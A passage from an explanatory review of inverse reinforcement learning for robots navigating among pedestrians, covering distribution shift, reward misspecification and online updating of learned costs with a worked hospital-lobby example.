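The researchers first tested learning from both successes and failures in a simulated grid world where a robot had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle. With successes and failures from five starting positions each, the method earned more of the true reward than ordinary maximum causal entropy learning. In one scenario, the advantage persisted when they used successes from 2,000 starting positions and still only five for failures. That is surprising if failures mainly make up for scarce successes. However, the comparison stopped after 60 iterations, so part of the advantage may come from faster learning.

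They also used 47 recordings of an expert steering a telepresence robot towards someone while avoiding another person. For safety, they used a simulator to produce 59 failures, in which the robot ran into people, followed them or stood too close. The model had 1,401 features, and the Hoeffding bound guarantees that feature averages from 47 paths are accurate only to within 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, so more evidence was badly needed.

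The results on these data favour the new method, but the test was indirect. Nobody knows the true reward of a human driver, so Shiarlis and colleagues fitted one reward to the successes and another to the failures, treated these rewards as the true ones, and generated new demonstrations from them. The test shows that the method can recover a reward of the kind it assumes, but not that the recovered reward is closer to what people want. They left trials on a robot to future work.

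Failures could help with the lobby's two-route problem, since someone could demonstrate an absurdly long detour. But calling a path a failure does not measure how bad it is. The modeller chooses λ, which sets how strongly the failures change the weights. Moving a robot and watching 20 people would measure the trade-off directly.

### Fewer simulated steps

"Sample-efficient" methods often reduce the number of trajectories the robot must generate, not the number of human demonstrations needed. Baghi and Dudek, for example, store the robot's past simulated trajectories and reuse them to estimate the partition function each time the reward changes, whereas older methods simulate new ones.

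| | Baghi and Dudek's method | Earlier deep method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated time steps until the features match | about 100,000 | about 10 million, still converging |
| Training time | 7.2 hours | 28.4 hours |
| Recorded pedestrians used for training | 365 | 365 |

Each step lasts 0.04 seconds, so the new method needs a little over one hour of simulated walking instead of more than 110. This would matter a great deal if the robot had to practise among real people. With the new method, the robot also reached its goals without collisions more often in two recordings that were not used in training. With both methods, it came close to people less often than the real pedestrians did, possibly because the simulated robot always walks alone and people in groups walk close together.

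Both columns have the same number of recorded people. If those 365 paths were independent, they would determine the averages of 22 features to within about 0.10, regardless of the method. The doorway robot that Kathuria and colleagues trained in 2025 needed very few demonstrations, but its artificial paths and smoothing fill the gaps with assumptions about the rest of the floor.

### Asking people, or keeping several answers

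Gleave and Toyer note that a program can also learn from people's comparisons of options, which avoids some ambiguities of watching them but takes more effort from those who answer. With route C closed, the hospital could ask visitors whether they would rather walk 12 metres with one close pass or 15 metres with none. If 29% prefer the longer walk, C is 0.4 times as popular as B, which again gives a cost of 1.43 per metre. People's answers to a questionnaire may differ from what they do when they are late for an appointment, so a few observed walks would be a useful check.

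When the modeller can neither ask questions nor try new layouts, they can still represent the uncertainty with *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which computes a probability for every cost function instead of returning a single one. In the two-route lobby, suppose that before seeing the recordings, the modeller treats every cost per metre from 0 to 3 as equally likely and has no preference among costs for a close pass. The recordings do not change that range, and the predicted share for route C runs from 5% to 51%, with an average of 22%. A robot could then plan for both a quiet and a busy route C. But according to Gleave and Toyer, the Bayesian approach is hard to scale, and researchers have demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments.

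## What happens when people or places differ from the training data

A cost function describes how people traded one inconvenience against another in the recordings, but a robot uses it on other days and often in other buildings. The best reason to expect it to work there is that a planner can apply the same costs to a new map, which it can't do with copied actions. Suppose the hospital moves the second parked robot from route A to the stretch that only route B uses, so that A has one close pass and B has two. With the fitted weights of 1.43 per metre and 3.37 per close pass, routes A, B and C now cost 17.6, 23.9 and 21.4, and the model predicts that 98% of people will take A. A program that copied the recorded turns would still send half of them along B, which is longer than A and now has more close passes. Ziebart and colleagues made this argument for pedestrians in 2009.

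The argument holds only if the features cover what matters in the new place, the recordings determined the weights (walks along A and B alone did not), and people choose as they did before. *Distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the situations encountered in use, can break any of these conditions. For a robot among pedestrians, the shift may be a new layout, a different population or crowd density, people's reactions to the robot itself, or a state that no demonstrator visited. Direct tests of learned costs have mainly used new layouts. The 2026 evidence on the other shifts comes from hand-written or directly trained controllers, so it applies to learned costs only by analogy.

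### A new layout

Shen, Habibi and How (2018), in *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections*, learned costs at one of three street intersections in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and tested them at the other two. They argue that a transferable model must not depend on the map's coordinates. It can use "distance to the kerb", for example, but not "walks north at this point". Their features record the type of ground underfoot (obstacle, road, pavement or crossing) and the mix of types 1 and 3 metres away. The mix matters because some people walked on the road, but only near crossings. Their model also penalises sharp turns, and it uses the action model of choice, not the path model.

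In the test, the model received 2.5 seconds of each walk and predicted the next 5 seconds. The table shows the average distance in metres between the predicted and real paths. The baseline learns typical velocities at each spot and was trained at the same intersection where it was tested.

| Tested at | Costs from Ames Street | Costs from Broadway | Costs from Vassar Street | Baseline, trained on site |
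|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames Street | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 2.44 |
| Broadway | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Vassar Street | 1.70 | 1.67 | 2.03 | 3.60 |

Costs learned from the Broadway recordings gave the best predictions everywhere, and those from Vassar Street gave the worst, even on Vassar Street. The quality of the recordings evidently mattered more than where they came from. Shen and colleagues suggest that people at Broadway kept more strictly to the pavements and crossings. They state that the Vassar Street costs still beat the baseline, but at Broadway these costs did slightly worse than the baseline.

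This is direct evidence that learned costs can transfer, and it agrees with the earlier results of Kitani and Ramón-Vigo on pairs of similar scenes. However, the researchers marked the likely goals at every intersection by hand, and the baseline received neither goals nor ground types. They also restricted the weights in advance, for example by fixing the cost of obstacles and requiring a road near a crossing to cost no more than a road far from one. Some of what transferred was therefore their knowledge of streets. Each intersection had only 20 to 32 test walks, and all three are in the same city and follow the same traffic rules.

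A hospital with a staircase would be a harder test for the weights learned in the lobby. The model has no feature for steps, so it would treat a ten-metre path with a flight of stairs the same as one without.

### A different population or a denser crowd

Small differences in people's preferences can greatly change which routes they take. If visitors on a busy morning mind each metre 20% more than the people in the recordings did, but mind close passes the same amount, the share taking route A rises from 30% to 48%, and the share taking C falls from 20% to 8%. Predictions for crowds also rely on the untested assumption that people mind a fifth close pass as much as the first, since the lobby recordings contain at most two per walk.

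*PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether rankings of navigation strategies hold when the simulated population changes. A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, read 600 synthetic descriptions of people and chose how each person would respond to a robot in eight standard encounters. Fixed formulas turned the answers into seven settings for a simulated pedestrian, such as preferred speed, clearance and reaction delay. Three hand-written strategies then steered a robot through the same 312 episodes with each of eight populations, for 7,488 runs in all. One swerves late, another pulls aside early and waits, and the third uses reciprocal collision avoidance.

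The cleanest comparison used the same 202 people twice and changed only the line about time pressure in their descriptions, from little or moderate pressure to a deadline. The researchers ranked each pair of strategies separately for every combination of layout, crowd density and robot speed, and counted how often the order reversed.

| Ranking based on | Reversed by the deadline | Reversed, averaged over all pairs of populations |
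|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel time | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| Average delay to pedestrians | 22.4% | 25.8% |
| Delay to the worst-affected tenth | 23.9% | 24.8% |

The late-swerving and reciprocal strategies delayed pedestrians less when there was a deadline, but the strategy that pulls aside early delayed them more. The robot's travel time is therefore a poor warning sign that a strategy has begun to work badly for people.

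Some of the reversals are probably noise. Each ranking rests on only three episodes, and a difference in delay of just over 0.02 seconds is enough to count. When Tan and colleagues randomly shuffled the motion settings among the people, which should remove most systematic differences between populations, the reversal rate for average delay fell only from 28.4% to 19.8%. Noise is less of a problem for the deadline comparison, because the same person fills each position in both runs. But a language model supplied the responses, and nobody has checked them against those of real people. The experiment also didn't include learned costs. Still, it suggests that modellers should test planners that use learned costs with several populations, and measure the effects on pedestrians as well as on the robot.

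Models trained on real recordings can also transfer poorly. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built training scenes for a robot from walking-tour videos filmed in 12 cities. To simulate pedestrians in one experiment, they considered a released version of Trajectron++, a neural network for predicting paths, trained on the ETH and UCY recordings. They report, without giving a figure, that it transferred poorly to their videos, so they trained a new version on 82,880 tracks of their own. The crowds, the cities and the moving camera all differ from ETH and UCY, and any of these differences might be responsible. Trajectron++ has no cost function, so this is again evidence by analogy, but researchers have fitted many pedestrian cost functions to the same two collections.

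### People who react to the robot

The lobby recordings show people walking past parked robots. Suppose a delivery robot now drives up and down route A, and people dislike this enough to add a cost of 1 to that route. The model has no feature for a moving robot, so its predictions stay the same, but A's true exponential weight falls from 0.30 to 0.30 × exp(−1) = 0.11. Dividing each route's weight by the new total of 0.81 gives the middle column of the table.

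| Route | Model's prediction | Share if the robot adds a cost of 1 | Share if the robot attracts people instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 14% | 54% |
| B | 50% | 62% | 33% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 13% |

If the robot waits whenever it predicts more than a 20% chance that the next walker will take A, it will wait for everybody, because it predicts 30%. This is needlessly cautious, since the robot's presence discourages people from taking A and only about one in seven does. The last column shows the opposite error. There, people are curious, so the robot's presence lowers the cost of A by 1 and more than half of them take it. A robot that plans for 30% is then not careful enough.

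People also differ in whether they react to a robot. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot among 20 pedestrians in a square 12 metres wide. All pedestrians avoided one another, but only reactive ones avoided the robot. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal with each controller, and its average path length when it did.

| Controller | Reactive crowd | Non-reactive crowd |
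|---|---|---|
| Trained among reactive people | 99.2%, 10.7 m | 59.5%, 11.6 m |
| Trained among non-reactive people | 100%, 16.2 m | 97.2%, 16.5 m |
| Trained among five kinds of crowd | 99.5%, 13.9 m | 91.9%, 15.1 m |
| Adapts to estimated reactions | 99.3%, 11.0 m | 95.5%, 15.8 m |

The controller that had learned to rely on people cooperating collided in two runs out of five when nobody cooperated. Training among people who did not react to the robot avoided these collisions, but made its paths about 50% longer in crowds that would have made room for it.

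The adaptive controller starts from the cautious network, which stays fixed, and adds adjustments learned among reactive people. A second network estimates from each person's past movement the probability that they are responding to the robot. The controller scales the adjustments using these estimates, giving more weight to people who are close and straight ahead. In a crowd with equal numbers of reactive and non-reactive people, the adaptive controller took shorter paths than the cautious one (13.6 metres versus 16.6) but had more collisions, succeeding 96.1% of the time versus 98.6%.

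None of these controllers uses a learned human cost. The closest comparison is with an older method that estimates who is reacting by applying Bayes' rule to a fixed cost for progress and safety. In simulation, this method was right 72.2% of the time and the network 84.8%, even though only the older method was given each person's true goal. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, the older method was right 68.8% of the time and the network 73.0%, averaged over the two kinds of people, so about two thirds of the network's advantage disappeared. The trials on a physical robot used the correct labels, so they did not test the estimates. In the 30 of those trials with simulated pedestrians, the adaptive controller succeeded every time, and the controller trained among reactive people succeeded 23 times.

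Wang and colleagues also found that training with pedestrians who don't react to the robot can be the safer choice. They trained their controller among pedestrians who repeated recorded movements, then tested it in Arena, a separate simulator whose pedestrians react according to social forces. It succeeded in 81.2% of 160 scenarios. A version trained among social-force pedestrians succeeded in only 58.1%, even though the test used the same type of pedestrian, and a version trained with the new Trajectron++ succeeded in 70.0%. Recorded pedestrians don't make room for a simulated robot, but they vary in speed and timing as real crowds do. The comparison suggests that this variety helped more than a crude model of reactions.

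### States that no demonstrator visited

People rarely end up facing a wall at arm's length or stuck in the middle of an oncoming group, so recordings of them contain little guidance for a robot in those positions. Programs that copy recorded actions are affected most. If such a program has a 2% chance at each half-metre step of leaving the situations it has seen, it will leave them on 38% of 12-metre walks, and after that it has nothing to copy.

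Wang and colleagues tested controllers on 2,155 episodes from cities that were not in the training videos. A controller that copied the movements of the person holding the camera reached its goal in 55.3% of episodes and hit pedestrians in 32.1%. A controller that learned by trial and error in the same reconstructed scenes reached its goal in 91.4% and hit pedestrians in 4.4%. The researchers attribute the difference to the second controller's practice with mistakes and recoveries, which the videos do not show.

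The result supports optimising an objective rather than copying actions, but the objective was written by hand, not learned. It rewarded progress and penalised collisions, delay, reversing and jerky turns. When a penalty for coming within 1.2 metres of anyone was added, success fell to 85.0%, collisions with pedestrians rose to 11.5%, and the robot spent more time within 1.2 metres of people. A cost that looks sensible can therefore lead a robot into worse situations, so a learned cost needs the same test before use.

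A planner with learned costs can find a path from any starting point, but its costs for places not visited in the training data are guesses. A robot in an unfamiliar state therefore needs both learned preferences and some limits set by hand, such as the cost that Shen and colleagues fixed for obstacles.

### How far a wrong model of choice distorts the costs

All the fitted costs also depend on a formula for how people choose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) count an error in that formula as harmless if, with unlimited data, the inferred reward still ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. For the maximum causal entropy model, they prove that the only harmless error is a wrong value for α, the number that sets how random people's choices are.

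With α included, the formula for the lobby is P(path) ∝ exp(−cost/α). The fit assumed that α was 1. If people are twice as random as that, α is 2 and the true costs are 2.85 per metre and 6.73 per close pass. All costs have doubled, so paths rank in the same order as before, and a close pass still adds as much cost as walking 2.4 metres.

An error about how people weigh the future can do far more damage. Suppose people divide equally between two routes of the same length. One has a close pass in the next second, and the other has two close passes about ten seconds later. A model without discounting can explain equal shares only if

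θ_close = 2 × θ_close,

which makes the cost of a close pass zero. If people actually give half weight to costs ten seconds away, both routes cost θ_close, and any value fits. People who strongly dislike close passes would appear not to mind them.

Skalse and Abate prove that the usual models of choice cannot guarantee the right ranking unless the modeller has the correct discount factor and transition probabilities. They also show that an inferred reward carries over safely when people start from different places, but is not guaranteed to when the transition probabilities change, even if the model of choice is correct. The sign that made drivers stop more often was an example.

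Their test is strict because it counts even the smallest change in the ranking as a failure. They also allow arbitrary rewards, and acknowledge that some of the negative results may not hold when rewards have a restricted form. A pedestrian model with two weights for a whole building is heavily restricted, so it may do better than the theorems suggest.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards instead of using a pass or fail test. It first removes differences due to shaping and overall scale, so two rewards that rank all policies alike are at distance 0, and a reward and its exact reverse are at distance 1. In the delivery robot example on route A, the fitted costs and people's actual costs are 0.42 apart if the choice of route is treated as a single decision. The paper concludes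 that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The lobby weights showed this kind of sensitivity when 0.1 metres of tracking noise turned both negative.

A model that infers the wrong preferences can still predict well in the place where it was fitted, because fitting forces it to match the averages recorded there. Its errors appear when the layout or the people change.

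### Noticing that the predictions have failed

A robot can at least check its predictions as it goes. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this with one number, β, in the action model:

P(action) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the best path that begins with that action).

The model assigns almost all the probability to the lowest-cost action when β is high, and equal probability to every action when β is zero. Researchers usually read β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the model explains the person's current behavior. After each movement, their method uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of about ten possible values of β. Older movements gradually lose influence, so confidence in the model can recover.

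Suppose a woman can step straight ahead or to either side, and each sidestep costs 2 more than a step ahead. For simplicity, assume β is either 2 or 0.1, with both values equally likely at first.

| Observed so far | Probability that β = 2 | Predicted chance that she steps straight ahead next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 67% |
| Three steps straight ahead | 94% | 93% |
| Then one sidestep | 48% | 66% |
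| Then a second sidestep | 5% | 41% |

Two unexpected steps are enough to spread the prediction over all three directions, and the planner then leaves more room, whatever her reason for turning.

To test this, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the updated β with two fixed values, 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, updating β kept the drone further from them and got it to its goal sooner than either fixed value. When people walked to an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the drone arrived several seconds earlier with the updated β. The tests used a handwritten human cost, distance to a goal, so they evaluate updating β and not a learned cost.

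The main drawback of wider predictions is that they leave the robot less free space, and it may freeze when several unpredictable people are nearby. Santjoko and colleagues add that a person who makes room for a robot also departs from the prediction, so a robot that responds only by widening its margins wastes that room. Fisac and colleagues assume that people do not react to the robot at all. They require the chance of a collision to stay below 1% at each moment of a path, but do not limit the total. Ten moments at 0.9% each would pass, though the total chance could be as high as 9%. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

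The check can also miss a failure completely. With the delivery robot on route A, people avoid A but choose the low-cost route B more often than before, so the value of β that best fits their choices rises from 1 to about 1.3. This higher β makes the robot rely more on its model, which still predicts that 28% of people will take A when only 14% do. Counting the people on A would reveal the problem, because the model predicts 30 out of 100, give or take about 5, and only 14 take it.

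*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to learning the costs themselves. Ordinary Bayesian methods compare the available cost functions only with one another, so one always ranks highest, even if all are poor. Bobu and colleagues instead compute a joint probability for θ and β. If β is low for every θ, no available cost function explains what the person did. In their example, someone pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. The robot can then use the low β to avoid treating the push as evidence about its other features.

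The method was tested on a robot arm with demonstrations and physical corrections, not on pedestrians. The paper notes that the method can mistake a missing feature for ordinary noise, particularly when the cost functions are flexible, and that only a lot of varied human input can correct this. The lobby is an extreme case because two weights can reproduce any split of walkers among three routes, as long as each route has some. With the robot on A, weights of 2.43 per metre and 6.37 per close pass fit perfectly, so β does not indicate a problem.

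The fault becomes visible once route D is open. D is one metre longer than A and has the same two close passes, but no delivery robot. People take D 0.65 times as often as A, but the new weights predict 0.09 times. Even then, a low β shows only that something is missing, and a person has to work out what it is.

### Updating the costs while the robot works

One response to a failed prediction is to refit the weights to people's current behavior. In the lobby, that would replace the original weights with 2.43 and 6.37. Suppose the hospital then moves the delivery robot from route A to route C, where the robot again adds a cost of 1.

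| Route | Actual share | Predicted by original weights | Predicted by updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 30% | 14% |
| B | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| C | 8% | 20% | 25% |

The update made the model fit the lobby exactly but made its next predictions worse, because it changed the general weights on distance and close passes to account for people's dislike of one moving robot. Keeping the old weights and adding a feature for the moving robot would have given the right answer in both cases, but someone has to recognise that the feature is needed.

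Fisac and colleagues therefore prefer to update quantities that a short observation can determine. Their robot keeps a running average of each person's walking speed, and can update the probabilities of that person's possible goals together with β. They suggest re-estimating other parts of the model when confidence in it falls, but warn that it is easy to overfit limited data. A full refit from a handful of people would be very unreliable, since even with data from 100 walkers, the cost of a metre could be anywhere between 0.6 and 2.2.

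Another drawback of updating by trial and error is that the robot makes its errors among people. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to adapt a trained controller to new conditions, including local rules to keep left or right of pedestrians. With two of the four, the robot succeeded less often and took longer to reach its goal during training, either for a time or throughout. The paper's own method keeps a diffusion model of acceptable movements fixed and learns only which random noise to feed into it, so the robot experiments mostly with movements that already avoid people. With this method, performance barely dropped in two of the four tasks and dropped a little in the other two.

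Each method trained for 5,000 simulated episodes of 8 metres. The same training among real people would take at least 11 hours of driving at the robot's top speed of one metre per second. The controllers have no learned human costs, which could be much easier to update for a convention like keeping left. If the cost function already has a feature for the side of passing, the modeller can watch people pass one another in the new building and change that one weight before the robot drives there.
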